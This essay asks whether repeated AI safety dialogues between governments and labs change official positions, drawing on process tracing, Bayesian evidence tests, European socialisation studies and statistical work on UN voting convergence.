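# Do safety dialogues change the positions of sceptical governments and AI labs?

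## What counts as a changed position, and how it could be shown

Safety dialogues are recurring meetings in which governments, companies or independent experts discuss the dangers of a technology and how to address them. They took shape during the Cold War, when American and Soviet officials and scientists met to discuss nuclear weapons. In recent years, similar meetings have covered artificial intelligence. Some bring together American and Chinese specialists, some include AI developers, and some are open to every UN member state. Many organisers hope that repeated talks will lead governments and companies that now refuse safety measures to accept them.

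Acting on that hope takes time. The Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security for seven years, starting about three years before ChatGPT was released. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part, said on the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that the subject is evolving faster than governments can keep up with, and that he now hears the same worry from Beijing. Developers release markedly more capable models within months. If talking changes policy but takes a decade, a strategy that relies on it will probably deliver its rules too late. If talking does not change policy, the meetings may be using up effort that could have been better used on pressure, payment or a smaller agreement among the willing.

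### Positions, holdouts and forums

A position is what a government or company officially says, votes for, signs or does on an issue, not what its delegates privately think. China took a position in November 2023 when it signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of advanced AI issued at a summit in England. If a Chinese scientist privately tells an American colleague that he fears losing control of AI, his government's position has not changed.

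A holdout is a state or company that refuses a rule or commitment most others in the forum accept. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about sixty countries signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain declined. Meta became a holdout that July, when it refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed. The term applies to one rule at a time, so China was not a holdout in Paris, where it signed the statement, although it is often cast as the reluctant party in Western discussions.

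Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In Track 1, officials talk to officials. An example is the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026, which Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Track 2 involves only outside experts, as in the Brookings–Tsinghua meetings. Edelman values Track 2 because it lets participants explore where policies might overlap while governments keep "total deniability". Track 1.5 mixes officials with outside experts. The UN conference in Geneva where Edelman recorded the podcast came close to that format, because the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency addressed the same gathering as Edelman and his Tsinghua counterpart, Xiao Qian.

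Forums also differ in whom they admit. An inclusive forum is open to all the states or firms concerned and usually decides by consensus. One example is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which every member state may join. An exclusive forum admits only chosen members, usually those already willing to act, such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which nine countries and the European Union launched in 2024 without China. A forum can also be open to all states but closed to firms. Edelman pointed out that "intergovernmental" generally means companies and civil society are excluded, which is awkward for a technology that private companies build.

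### The ladder of change

Between a good conversation and a safer world lie several steps, and an outside observer can see some of them much better than others.

| Rung | An AI example | Where an outsider might see it |
|---|---|---|
| Private views | A delegate comes to think that AI could help terrorists make a pathogen | Interviews and memoirs, often years later |
| Public statements | A president announces talks on AI risk | Speeches, fact sheets, communiqués |
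| Votes and signatures | A government signs a declaration, or a firm signs a code | Voting records, signed texts |
| Domestic rules | A law obliges developers to test models before release | Statutes, published company policies |
| Behaviour | Developers run the tests and hold back a model that fails | Audits, inspections, incident reports |

A change at one level does not prove a change at the next. A delegate may change his mind but have no one at home to tell. Edelman acknowledged that people outside government are not the government, and that officials can adopt some of a dialogue's ideas or none. A public statement may come years before a signed text, or take its place. On the day the September 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi closed, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) recorded no formal AI agreement. A White House fact sheet followed that night.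 Conduct can also lag behind a signature. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, but several missed the deadline.

Change need not start at the bottom of the ladder either. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, four years before the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty opened for signature, but its Senate voted the treaty down in 1999 and it has never ratified it. Frank Schimmelfennig studied how the European Union and NATO came to admit the formerly communist states. He found that self-interested governments invoked the community's own norms to win arguments, and the group ended up following its rules although its members' preferences had not changed. The political scientist Jeffrey Checkel praised the study in *International Institutions and Global Governance* (2013), a review of four books on international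 organisations. For AI, Schimmelfennig's finding means that a government could accept a safety rule while all its delegates still think the rule is foolish.

### What else could have moved them

Suppose a government does climb a rung some time after a dialogue. The dialogue has at least five rivals for the credit.

A government or lab may have changed its position, or been inclined to, before it joined a forum. Crediting the forum with that change mistakes a selection effect for influence. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, on 26 July 2023, five days after all four had given the White House a set of voluntary safety commitments. A later comparison with other firms would have found the forum's founders more committed, but the forum could not have influenced those particular promises.

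The effect of material incentives is harder to separate from the effect of talk, because the two often come together. Judith Kelley's book on ethnic minorities in Eastern Europe after the Cold War, another of the four that Checkel reviewed, distinguishes organisations that made membership conditional on better laws from those that used only persuasion, shame and praise. AI talks also offer rewards. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former officials value AI safety talks for the insight they give Washington into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Joining talks for that reason does not mean that a government has changed its view of safety.

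Outside shocks can alarm everyone at once. The Atlantic Council, in *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), attributed AI's place at the top of the two leaders' agenda to concern about catastrophic risks, which a leader who had never heard of a Track 2 meeting could share. Earlier talks may still have shaped how officials understood the news, but that claim is subtler and harder to test.

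A change of government can quickly reverse a position. In January 2025, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office. If Biden had opposed such an order and Trump had introduced one, some organiser of safety dialogues would almost certainly have claimed a success, even though the change came from an election.

Governments also imitate each other, so a state can copy a fashionable institution without being persuaded of anything. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and Japan, Singapore and Canada set up their own over the following year.

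These rival explanations imply different timing and different documentary evidence. If selection explains the shift, signs of it should predate the first meeting. If a bargain does, the shift should follow an offer or a threat, and might lapse when the offer does. If a shock does, states that took part in the dialogue and states that did not should both shift. If a change of government does, the shift should arrive with the new government's own people. If imitation does, the documents should cite the model that was copied. If the dialogue mattered, records should connect the meeting, through named people, to the office that made the decision.

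### Process tracing

Process tracing, a method from political science, tests a causal claim within one case by checking whether each step the claim predicts left evidence. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011), a teaching article, illustrates the method with a Sherlock Holmes story. The method suits questions about safety dialogues because researchers cannot compare China or the United States with the same country over the last ten years without the meetings.

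Collier insists that description come first, because a researcher cannot trace a change without good snapshots of how things stood at several moments. His example is Nina Tannenwald's study of why the United States did not use nuclear weapons after 1945. Before she could argue that a "nuclear taboo" restrained policymakers, she had to establish that people reacted with horror to the bombing of Japan, how widespread the horror was, and that it amounted to a taboo. For AI, a researcher must likewise establish exactly what the official position was before the dialogue began, and which rung it was on.

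A hoop test checks for evidence that must exist if a claim is true. If a dialogue changed a ministry's policy, somebody in the ministry must have learned of its ideas before the policy changed. Failing the test nearly rules out the claim, but passing it proves little, because ministries learn of many ideas. A smoking-gun test checks for evidence that is hard to explain unless the claim is true, such as minutes in which a minister changes sides and gives the dialogue's findings as the reason. Finding such minutes strongly supports the claim, while not finding them weakens it only slightly. Collier also describes tests that are decisive both ways and tests that are weak both ways, and he warns against treating the boundaries between classes as rigid.

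Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, puts all these tests on one scale:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, before considering the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

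Suppose a government that has always refused to require safety tests of AI models announces that it will require them, eighteen months after a Track 2 dialogue on the subject. A researcher gives a probability of 0.2 to the claim that, without the dialogue, the government would not have moved when it did, so the prior odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The researcher then finds that the minister's speech used an argument the dialogue had circulated. Because the argument had also appeared in newspapers, the researcher judges this evidence only twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The posterior odds are 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, a probability of about 0.33, so the claim is more likely than before but still probably false.

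The same starting point of 0.2 shows how the kinds of evidence differ:

| Invented evidence | Chance of finding it if the dialogue mattered | Chance if it did not | New probability if found | New probability if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech echoes the dialogue's argument | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Officials received the dialogue's paper before drafting (hoop) | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
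| Minutes show a minister changing sides because of the paper (smoking gun) | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

Raising the claim's probability from 0.2 to 0.9 takes a combined likelihood ratio of 36. Friendly testimony will rarely supply that, even in quantity, because testimony from five people who attended the same meeting is closer to one piece of evidence than to five. Deniability also weakens the hoop test. Suppose the paper passed from hand to hand and officials kept few records, so that the chance of finding proof of receipt is only 0.3 if the dialogue mattered and 0.2 if it did not. Failing to find proof then lowers the probability from 0.2 to about 0.18, rather than to 0.03 as before. The secrecy that makes Track 2 attractive to governments therefore makes claims about it hard to refute or establish.

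The wording of the claim matters too. In a 2019 addendum, Collier drew attention to Sherry Zaks's point that rival explanations need not exclude one another. If a trade threat and a dialogue were both necessary, asking which one changed the position forces a false choice. Asking whether the position would have changed without the dialogue avoids this problem.

### Where the method goes wrong

Checkel is a leading advocate of process tracing, but his main complaint in 2013 was that scholars using it trace only the explanation they favour. Most outcomes could have come about in several ways, a problem the literature calls equifinality. Checkel argues that researchers should therefore spell out how each serious rival explanation would have worked and what evidence it would have left, then look for that evidence too. He considers it inadequate to list the alternatives in an opening chapter and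 dismiss them there.

Checkel held even admirable work to this standard. Séverine Autesserre spent eighteen months in the field, mostly in Congo, and conducted more than 330 interviews to show that a shared culture among peacekeepers made their mission fail. She discussed other explanations, but Checkel wanted her to take the most plausible one, perhaps national interests, and show where in the process it predicted something different from what she found. A study that interviews thirty participants in an AI dialogue and learns that they think it mattered would fall far short of this standard.

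Other faults make this one worse. Researchers often don't say in advance what they expect to find, so almost any document can count as support afterwards. An outcome may have so many causes that nobody can isolate the contribution of one. Checkel also criticises Kelley for invoking socialisation, the adoption of a group's norms, while measuring only weak proxies for it. Inferring a delegate's private beliefs from his government's press releases would be the same kind of mistake.

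Checkel criticised his own team's volume on socialisation in European institutions for following small-scale processes so closely that a search of the text finds almost no mention of power. He had warned of this risk years before in *It's the Process Stupid!* (Checkel, 2005), where he also cautioned about how much data the method demands. A study of Washington and Beijing would make the same error if it traced their meetings in detail but left out chips, tariffs and Taiwan.

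By 2024 Checkel thought the method was starting to "hit a wall". In *Process Analytics in Political Science* (Checkel, 2024), he objects that assigning probabilities to hypotheses breaks a continuous process into static pieces and draws attention away from the mechanism. Tasha Fairfield and Andrew Charman, who developed the Bayesian version, reply that its logic fits any philosophy of science. They seem right about the simple use above, because the formula only makes a researcher state how likely the evidence would be if the favoured story were false. But the formula cannot improve bad inputs, and Checkel's more practical complaint is that process tracers neglect research ethics and the work of getting good inputs from interviews, archives and fieldwork. Both problems are acute for AI dialogues. The people who know most about what passed between a Track 2 meeting and a ministry have often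 given years to the project and would like it to have mattered, and a Chinese or American participant who describes that channel candidly may suffer for it at home.

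## How repeated meetings could change what a government wants

Process tracing can only check steps that somebody has predicted, so testing whether safety dialogues change positions requires an account of what happens between the first meeting and the changed position. The most developed accounts come from research on Europe, where national officials meet unusually often. *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe* (Checkel 2005) names three mechanisms: strategic calculation, role playing and normative suasion.

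### The mechanisms

In strategic calculation, a government complies because a forum's rewards or penalties make it worthwhile, and its aims stay the same. The rewards may be material, such as market access, or social, such as prestige. If this is why a government complies, compliance should weaken when the reward goes, and internal papers should show officials weighing the gains and losses. Schimmelfennig (2005), in *Strategic Calculation and International Socialization*, concluded that the conditions for joining the EU and NATO were necessary for lasting compliance among the Central and Eastern European countries that had violated liberal norms.

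In role playing, a newcomer to a group makes mistakes, learns what the other members expect, and then does it without working out each time whether it is in his interest. Political scientists call this the logic of appropriateness, as opposed to the "logic of anticipated consequences". *The Institutional Dynamics of International Political Orders* (March and Olsen, 1998) describes both. The newcomer becomes a competent member but may still disagree with the group's aims. An observer should see a delegate make mistakes early on and later behave as the group expects, even when nobody would punish a lapse. The delegate might stop behaving this way after moving to another post.

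Checkel calls persuasion "normative suasion". It requires a speaker who offers arguments instead of deals and a listener who is free to refuse. The listener comes to think that a rule is right, or to want something he did not want before. The strongest evidence of persuasion is a delegate defending the new view to his own superiors at some risk to his standing. Checkel also looks at whether people give the same reasons in different company, because he expects those who only pretend to have changed their minds to give different ones.

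Alastair Iain Johnston, who studied China in arms control forums, classifies these processes differently from Checkel. *Treating International Institutions as Social Environments* (Johnston, 2001) describes persuasion and social influence, and his later book on China adds mimicking. Persuasion is the same as Checkel's normative suasion. Social influence falls within Checkel's strategic calculation, because a government that goes along to win applause is still weighing a reward. The distinction is still useful because applause, unlike a bribe, works only when it comes from a group whose opinion the government values. Mimicking means copying what others do in an unfamiliar setting to save effort. It resembles early role playing, but a government that mimics may copy a form, such as an office with the right name, without understanding the role that goes with it.

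A government can also change its position by learning a fact. Checkel calls this simple learning, in which new information changes a government's strategy but not its preferences. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government counts an AI catastrophe as a loss of 1,000 units and puts the chance of one at 0.1 per cent a year. A testing rule would halve that chance but impose a burden of 2 units a year. The rule would prevent an expected loss of 0.001 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 0.5 units a year, so the government refuses it. Scientists at a dialogue then present evidence that raises the estimate to 1 per cent. The rule would now prevent an expected loss of 5 units a year, so the government accepts it, although it still counts a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000 units.

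This may be the most promising route for AI safety, because it doesn't require a government to change its loyalties or ambitions. Officials who read the same evidence without attending should also change their views, so a dialogue deserves credit only if it brought the evidence sooner or made it more believable. In practice, learning and persuasion are hard to separate. Checkel defines persuasion as a process that changes "attitudes about cause and effect", which covers much ordinary learning, and an organiser could easily report that delegates were persuaded when they had only learned some facts.

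### When persuasion should work

From experiments in social psychology, Checkel (2001), in *Why Comply?*, drew five conditions that should make persuasion more likely. Andrew Moravcsik, a political scientist who explains European integration by governments' economic interests, relative power and need for credible commitments, replied that self-interest predicts much the same thing in each case. Moravcsik, in *Bringing Constructivist Integration Theory Out of the Clouds*, offered these pairings:

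| Checkel's condition | Moravcsik's explanation from self-interest |
|---|---|
| The issue is new and uncertain | New information is worth more, so it pays to gather it |
| The listener has few contrary beliefs | Past experience gives no reason to doubt the message |
| The speaker has authority in a group that the listener belongs to or wants to join | The speaker shares the listener's goals and can be trusted, or controls admission |
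| The speaker argues and does not lecture | The speaker backs the claim with payments, threats or costly commitments |
| The meeting is private and unpolitical | The choice of audience strengthens the groups that favour agreement |

Frequent contact does not appear in the table, although organisers of dialogues tend to rely on it. Jeffrey Lewis, whose study of EU ambassadors comes next, argues that the number of meetings matters less than their intensity, meaning how many issues the same people handle together and for how long. He says it also matters that the meetings are insulated from domestic politics, so that neither voters nor rival ministries can watch.

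A comparison of two expert committees supports the claim about politics. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg, set them up in the early 1990s, one on national minorities and the other on nationality law. The war in Bosnia made minorities a highly contentious subject, and that committee's members spent five years restating fixed positions. Nationality law was less contentious. Checkel reports in *Persuasion in International Institutions* that people in one of that committee's small working groups argued openly about what nationality meant, and that at least two appeared to rethink their views, though this is a small result. Scholars of human rights campaigns, including Thomas Risse and Kathryn Sikkink, dispute the value of privacy. They argue that leaders who adopt the language of rights in public become trapped by it and eventually mean it. Checkel doubts that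 anyone has shown how this change in belief happens.

AI dialogues meet some of these conditions better than others. Many officials are new to AI and have few settled views on it, though that will be less true each year. But rivalry over chips makes it hard to keep politics out of a US–China meeting, and American officials don't want to join a Chinese in-group. Checkel also warns that even successful persuasion can go wrong, because a small private group can talk itself into a shared mistake.

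### The ambassadors in Brussels

The European Union's Committee of Permanent Representatives, known as Coreper, comes close to the ideal setting. Its members, the member states' ambassadors to the EU and their deputies, meet weekly to prepare ministers' decisions on almost every subject. They stay in the job for about five years on average. They discuss the hardest problems over lunches without note-takers or interpreters, and they keep experts from the capitals out of their meetings.

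Lewis (2005), in *The Janus Face of Brussels*, asked whether working in Coreper changes what ambassadors want as well as how they bargain. He conducted 118 interviews between 1996 and 2003 with ambassadors, deputies, their advisers and EU officials. Because Coreper may attract people who already think its way, he asked how their conduct had changed since they arrived, sought out newcomers, and interviewed some people again later. The newcomers told similar stories, which are good evidence for role playing. They had begun by treating colleagues as opponents, and found that a delegate who merely read out his instructions dropped out of the discussion.

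Lewis tests for persuasion using a 1994 directive that let EU citizens vote and stand in local elections wherever in the Union they lived. It gave about 5.3 million people a vote. Adoption required unanimity, and six delegations wanted exemptions. Ordinary bargaining, which Lewis calls "diplomacy 101", should have led to veto threats and a directive full of exemptions.

Governments won few exemptions. Luxembourg, where nearly 30 per cent of the electorate came from other EU countries, obtained a residence requirement. Belgium obtained a narrow exemption for towns where new voters might upset the balance between language communities. France could restrict local offices that help to elect its Senate, but it failed to win a 20 per cent cap on foreign councillors in towns with many foreign EU voters. Denmark, Greece and Austria got nothing, but no government threatened a veto. When the Austrian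 ambassador asked for the logical argument against his request, the German chairman replied sharply that he did not have to explain.

Some of this restraint is weaker evidence than Lewis suggests. Austria joined the Union in January 1995, two weeks after ministers adopted the directive, so it could not have vetoed it. The exchange with the chairman also looks like a rough form of social influence, with hardly any argument.

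The French ambassador is the strongest case of persuasion. By Lewis's account, he became convinced that the cap violated equal treatment and that Belgium had a real problem, and then used his seniority to bring his foreign minister round, as we would expect if he had been persuaded. Lewis says that he checked participants' accounts against one another, but he cites only one interview for the ambassador going "out on a limb" in Paris, and it dates from May 2000, more than five years later. France also kept the exemption that protected its Senate, and a hard bargainer might well have given up the cap at that point without being persuaded. The Portuguese ambassador, who had instructions to oppose any exemption, agreed with his minister to abstain. Lewis thinks this was partly calculated, because abstaining earned goodwill for the future.

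### Citizenship in Germany and Ukraine

In *Why Comply?*, Checkel traced how ideas discussed in meetings entered national law. During the 1990s the Council of Europe promoted more inclusive citizenship, including tolerance of dual nationality and stronger rights for minorities. To study why governments went along, Checkel compared Germany, which had a 1913 citizenship law and open, contentious politics, with newly independent Ukraine, where a few officials made most decisions. He interviewed 85 people, some of them twice, and asked many to rank coercion, bargaining, emulation and persuasion by how well each described their discussions. He then compared their answers with press coverage and confidential Council documents.

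Checkel found little persuasion in Germany. Churches, trade unions and immigrant groups had wanted citizenship reform for years and used the European norms to press the government for it. One campaign collected over a million signatures for dual citizenship. The leader of a Turkish organisation in Berlin was thrilled when Checkel showed him a draft of the new European treaty, because it strengthened his case. Chancellor Helmut Kohl was still warning against concessions in late 1997. Reform came in 1999, after voters had replaced his government, and Checkel credits the new generation of politicians and domestic interest groups more than the Council of Europe. He found hints of real persuasion only among younger politicians, including some in Kohl's party and others of the generation of his Social Democratic successor, Gerhard Schröder.

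In Ukraine, by contrast, Petro Chaliy, an academic who had worked on constitutional law and local government, came to run the president's citizenship department with few fixed ideas about citizenship. An interdepartmental commission under the deputy foreign minister, Boris Tarasyuk, met privately for two years from June 1993 and took advice from Council of Europe experts. Most of the participants whom Checkel questioned chose persuasion as the best description of these exchanges, and Chaliy's own articles were consistent with this. The 1996 constitution took an inclusive approach to citizenship.

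Checkel doesn't fully rule out a rival explanation, that Ukraine was courting the West for protection against Russia. He argued that most of the learning took place in 1993 and early 1994, before Leonid Kuchma won the presidency in July 1994 and turned the country westward. But the commission existed to handle Ukraine's admission to the Council of Europe, so its members already had a reason to agree with the Council's experts. Ukraine had also passed its law on national minorities in June 1992, a year before the commission began work, so the commission could not have shaped that law, though earlier contacts with Strasbourg may have. Checkel describes the two cases as "plausibility probes", and they cannot show which of his five conditions mattered.

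### The rationalist objection

Moravcsik objects that economic and political interests at home shape what governments want, and that governments then bargain with the power they have. He accepts that officials hold ideas, often sincerely, and does not claim that diplomats lie about having changed their minds, but he argues that ideas mostly serve as "transmission belts" for those interests. Meetings can still reveal new options and help governments strike better deals.

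Moravcsik's example is Charles de Gaulle. The French president persuaded his associates and foreign leaders that a grand vision guided his European policy, and he probably believed it himself. Yet the policy followed the same French commercial interests that governments before and after him pursued. An interviewer who correctly concluded that de Gaulle was sincere could still have mistaken the cause of his policy. Checkel's consistency test therefore cannot establish whether persuasion caused a policy, and Moravcsik adds that opportunists are often the best at producing a consistent story. Checkel replied that his five conditions show where to look for persuasion and his interviews show whether it took place, but an interviewer could still mistake a leader's sincere belief for the cause of a policy.

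The realist John Mearsheimer argued in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) that institutions reflect the distribution of power among states and have almost no independent effect on what states do. On this view, a forum moves a government about as far as the forum's strong members could have pushed it without the forum.

Checkel's comparison of Ukraine and Germany supports the sceptics' view quite well. Ukraine, which was poor and seeking admission, moved towards the Council of Europe's norms, while rich and powerful Germany waited for its own voters to favour change. Checkel has acknowledged the difficulty, asking whether persuasion in such bodies ever produces an outcome that powerful states dislike.

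Lewis's case is harder to explain by power and fixed preferences. Belgium, a small state, got its exemption while France lost one of its two requests, and governments with vetoes settled for less than their instructions demanded. But the member states had already promised local voting rights in the Maastricht Treaty, with a deadline of 31 December 1994, and many capitals had told their ambassadors to settle the matter quietly. The talks changed the terms of a bargain that the governments already wanted. A government holding out on AI safety would have to start wanting a bargain, which is a larger change than any that Lewis documented.

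Rationalists and constructivists have since moved closer. In 2005 Zürn and Checkel reinterpreted every study in the volume that contained Lewis's article, in both rationalist and constructivist terms, and concluded that rational choice had much to contribute. Lewis also says that his findings do not contradict a rationalist reading. Organisers of safety talks can therefore take persuasion seriously as a possibility, but they have no European case in which persuasion alone clearly changed what a government wanted.

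### From a persuaded delegate to a changed state

Both studies concern people who were very close to power. Ministers approve without discussion the items Coreper has already agreed, and after the decisive lunch on 7 December 1994 the ambassadors telephoned their foreign ministers. Chaliy ran the department responsible for the policy. An academic at an unofficial AI dialogue has neither advantage, so needs some channel to the officials who decide.

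Private meetings can make delegates easier to persuade, but they can also make it harder for those delegates to influence their own governments. A delegate who changes his mind in private returns to colleagues who heard none of the arguments and may suspect him of disloyalty. Dietrich von Kyaw, Germany's ambassador in Brussels, joked that his home ministry called him the *ständiger Verräter* (permanent traitor) instead of the *ständiger Vertreter* (permanent representative). The suspicion seems largely unfounded, because Checkel (2004), in *Social Mechanisms and the Quality of Cooperation*, reported little evidence of officials "going native" in EU institutions.

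Sometimes a government changes its position without being persuaded that the new one is better. Ambassadors in Lewis's study described asking colleagues to exaggerate their opposition, so that they could report a "black eye" to their capital and obtain new instructions. A ministry that gives way after such a report does so because it thinks it is isolated, and it may change back if it learns otherwise.

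Even a sincere convert in high office may not last. Ukraine's human rights groups were ecstatic when one of their own, Serhiy Holovaty, became justice minister in September 1995, but he lost the post in less than two years. A convert's influence also depends on domestic institutions. Checkel thinks that a few persuaded officials could change Ukraine's policy because the state was centralised and faced little pressure from outside government, whereas in Germany they had to compete with parties, churches and voters. If so, a persuaded adviser would have more influence in Beijing than in Washington, where Congress, the courts and the companies all have a say. But the lack of outside pressure also gave Ukraine's officials little reason to build the machinery that their new policies needed. Within a few years Ukraine, once the Council of Europe's star pupil, was in trouble over the Crimean Tatars,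 the status of the Russian language and the death penalty, although Checkel believed that the officials he had interviewed still held their new views.

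## Whether states that meet in the same organisations grow more alike

The ambassadors in Brussels and the officials in Kyiv numbered a few dozen people, so unusual personalities could explain either outcome. Statistical studies test more broadly whether two governments' official positions move closer together after they share more international organisations. This requires a yearly score of how alike any two governments are. Most researchers build one from votes in the UN General Assembly, where almost every state votes on dozens of resolutions a year, few of which are binding.

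### Measuring agreement

The usual score, known as S, comes from the political scientists Curtis Signorino and Jeffrey Ritter. Researchers code each vote as 1 for yes, 2 for abstain and 3 for no, and add up the gaps between two states across the year:

S = 1 − 2 × (distance / largest possible distance)

If two states vote alike on six of ten votes, differ by an abstention on two (a gap of 1 each) and oppose each other on two (a gap of 2 each), the distance between them is 6 out of a possible 20, and S = 1 − 2 × 6/20 = 0.4. If in a later year they vote alike on eight and differ by an abstention on two, the distance falls to 2 and S rises to 0.8. S ranges from −1 for states that always oppose each other to 1 for states that always vote together.

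S can also rise when neither government has changed its mind. Suppose two states oppose each other on three resolutions about the Middle East and agree on seven others. The distance is again 6 and S is 0.4. The next year the Assembly votes on the same ten resolutions and on ten uncontroversial new ones, which both states support. The distance is still 6, but the largest possible distance is now 40, so S rises to 0.7.

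Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten published a remedy in 2017. They estimate each state's position on a line each year, its "ideal point", and the thresholds on that line at which states switch from yes to abstaining and from abstaining to no on each resolution. When every state supports a resolution, both thresholds lie beyond the last state on the line, so the vote gives almost no information about how far apart two states are. Ten such votes barely change the estimates. The Assembly also votes on some resolutions year after year in nearly the same words. Bailey and his colleagues hold the thresholds for those resolutions fixed, so the model treats a state's changed vote on one of them as a change in that state's position. But the estimates still come from votes, and a government may vote against its own view because an ally asked it to.

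### Small effects that add up

Bearce and Bondanella (2007), in *Intergovernmental Organizations, Socialization, and Member-State Interest Convergence*, found that S rises when two states share more "structured" organisations, roughly those with permanent bodies and staff. This held both worldwide and in narrower regional samples. The effect grew as they lengthened the gap between measuring shared membership and measuring S, up to four years. Slow socialisation would produce that pattern, whereas an organisation that only informed its members about one another should have its effect quickly.

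They also found that unstructured organisations had no effect, and that the effect of structured ones weakened as the power gap between the two states widened. They link the second result to the theory that great powers often use organisations to coerce other states.

Bondanella (2009), in *Intergovernmental Organizations and the Determinants of Member State Interest Convergence*, carried the test further by counting what each organisation contains: its main organs, committees, working groups and secretariat divisions. Her sample covers pairs of states from 1975 to 1991, one observation per pair per year, 145,888 in all. In simplified form, her regression is:

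S this year = constant for the pair + 0.709 × S last year + b × shared sub-bodies five years ago + controls

The constant for each pair accounts for whatever makes the two states permanently similar or different, such as a shared colonial past. Including last year's score controls for the pair's starting point. The five-year delay gives ideas time to spread from a committee to a ministry and reduces the risk of a selection effect. The controls include trade, alliances, wealth, military power and the difference between the two political systems.

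For the count of shared sub-bodies, b is 0.000064. The average pair shared about 607 sub-bodies, and a rise of one standard deviation, or 152 more, goes with an increase in S of 0.0098 in the first year that the effect appears. This is small on a scale from −1 to 1, but the pair keeps 0.709 of the gain the following year and adds another 0.0098, for a total of 0.0167. The total reaches 0.028 after five years and levels off at 0.0098 / (1 − 0.709), or about 0.034.

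Even the accumulated effect is modest. An increase of 0.034 is equivalent to one state moving from abstaining to yes on three or four votes in a hundred. That is about a ninth of the standard deviation of S across pairs (0.301), and it takes 152 extra committees and divisions to produce. The true long-run effect may be somewhat higher, because including both a constant for each pair and last year's score tends to lower the 0.709 estimate in a panel this short. If the real value were 0.8, the effect would build up to 0.049.

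Bondanella tested whether bloc voting explained the result by dropping pairs that voted almost entirely together or almost entirely against each other. With only scores between −0.7 and 0.7 left, b was still 0.000050. The agenda problem is harder to dismiss. She controls for a steady trend over time and for the Cold War, but not for each year separately, so a year with an unusual agenda could distort many scores. The trend also became more than twice as steep, from −0.0007 to −0.0018 a year, when she replaced her count of organisations with a count of sub-bodies. Sub-bodies multiplied over the period, so part of b may depend on how the regression separates their growth from the trend.

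### Which organisations, and which pairs

*Intergovernmental Organizations, Interaction, and Member State Interest Convergence* (Taninchev, 2015) is by the same researcher under a later surname. She argues that contact gives officials chances to persuade each other, and that they can be persuaded about causes and effects without coming to identify with one another. This resembles the learning route that seemed most promising for AI. She tested three hypotheses about the features of organisations, and her findings supported the general theory but went against one of the hypotheses.

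Her thesis quantifies the comparison. Each row below shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation rise, and the last column applies the accumulation sum described above.

| Increase in what two states share | Rise in S, first year | Rise in S, accumulated |
|---|---|---|
| 152 sub-bodies of any kind | 0.0098 | 0.034 |
| 64 secretariat and technical divisions | 0.0054 | 0.019 |
| 1.2 organisations covering more than two issue areas | 0.0030 | 0.010 |
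| 3 organisations with more than nine sub-bodies | 0.0018 | 0.006 |
| 2.5 bodies in which ministers meet | 0.0007 | 0.002 |

Bondanella had expected ministers to matter most, because they can change policy at home. In separate regressions, ministerial meetings did have a larger coefficient than technical divisions (0.00029 against 0.000085). When she included both in one regression, the ministerial coefficient fell to 0.000034, statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the technical one barely changed. I would be cautious about treating this as a reason for AI summit organisers to spend more on working groups, since secretariat staff are not national delegates, and the number of divisions may mostly reflect how large and busy an organisation is.

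Sharing a political system did not consistently make states converge more. Bondanella expected two democracies to converge most, on the theory that liberal-minded people are open to argument and trust those who share their values. With shared sub-bodies as the measure, two autocracies converged most (0.000085 per sub-body), followed by mixed pairs (0.000057) and two democracies (0.000044). With organisations covering many issues as the measure, mixed pairs converged most (0.0029 per organisation), followed by autocracies (0.0021), and the effect for two democracies was close to zero. Democracies may have had little room to converge because they already voted alike. Shared language, religion or ethnicity strengthened the effect, as she predicted. The United States and China are a mixed pair, so neither measure gives a reason to dismiss contact between them.

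### Speeches instead of votes

All these results depend on UN votes, which governments often coordinate. Chelotti, Dasandi and Jankin (2022), in *Do intergovernmental organizations have a socialization effect on member state preferences?*, interviewed ten representatives of EU members' missions to the UN and two officials from the EU's delegation. The interviewees described meeting every morning during Assembly sessions to agree on votes. When Cyprus wanted to abstain on a resolution about Georgia, other members lobbied it to join the common position. A high S between two EU members may therefore reflect successful pressure to vote the same way.

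The same diplomats said that nobody coordinates the speech each country gives in the General Debate, which opens the Assembly's session every September. A German official called these speeches "the most sovereign thing that a country does" as a UN member. Leaders may still posture in them, but with less pressure from allies. Chelotti and his colleagues therefore used the speeches from 1971 to 2014 to measure countries' positions.

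Their method, Wordscores, starts with two reference texts at opposite ends of a scale. One scale runs from the EU's speech to Russia's, and the other from the EU's speech to the American one. Each word's score depends on how often it appears in the two texts. If the EU end is +1 and the Russian end is −1, a word that appears 30 times per 10,000 words in the EU speech and 10 times per 10,000 in the Russian one is three times as common in the EU speech, so it scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. A country's position is the average score of the words in its speech, and the researchers repeated this for each year. The method measures vocabulary and emphasis, so a speech praising sanctions and one condemning them could get similar scores.

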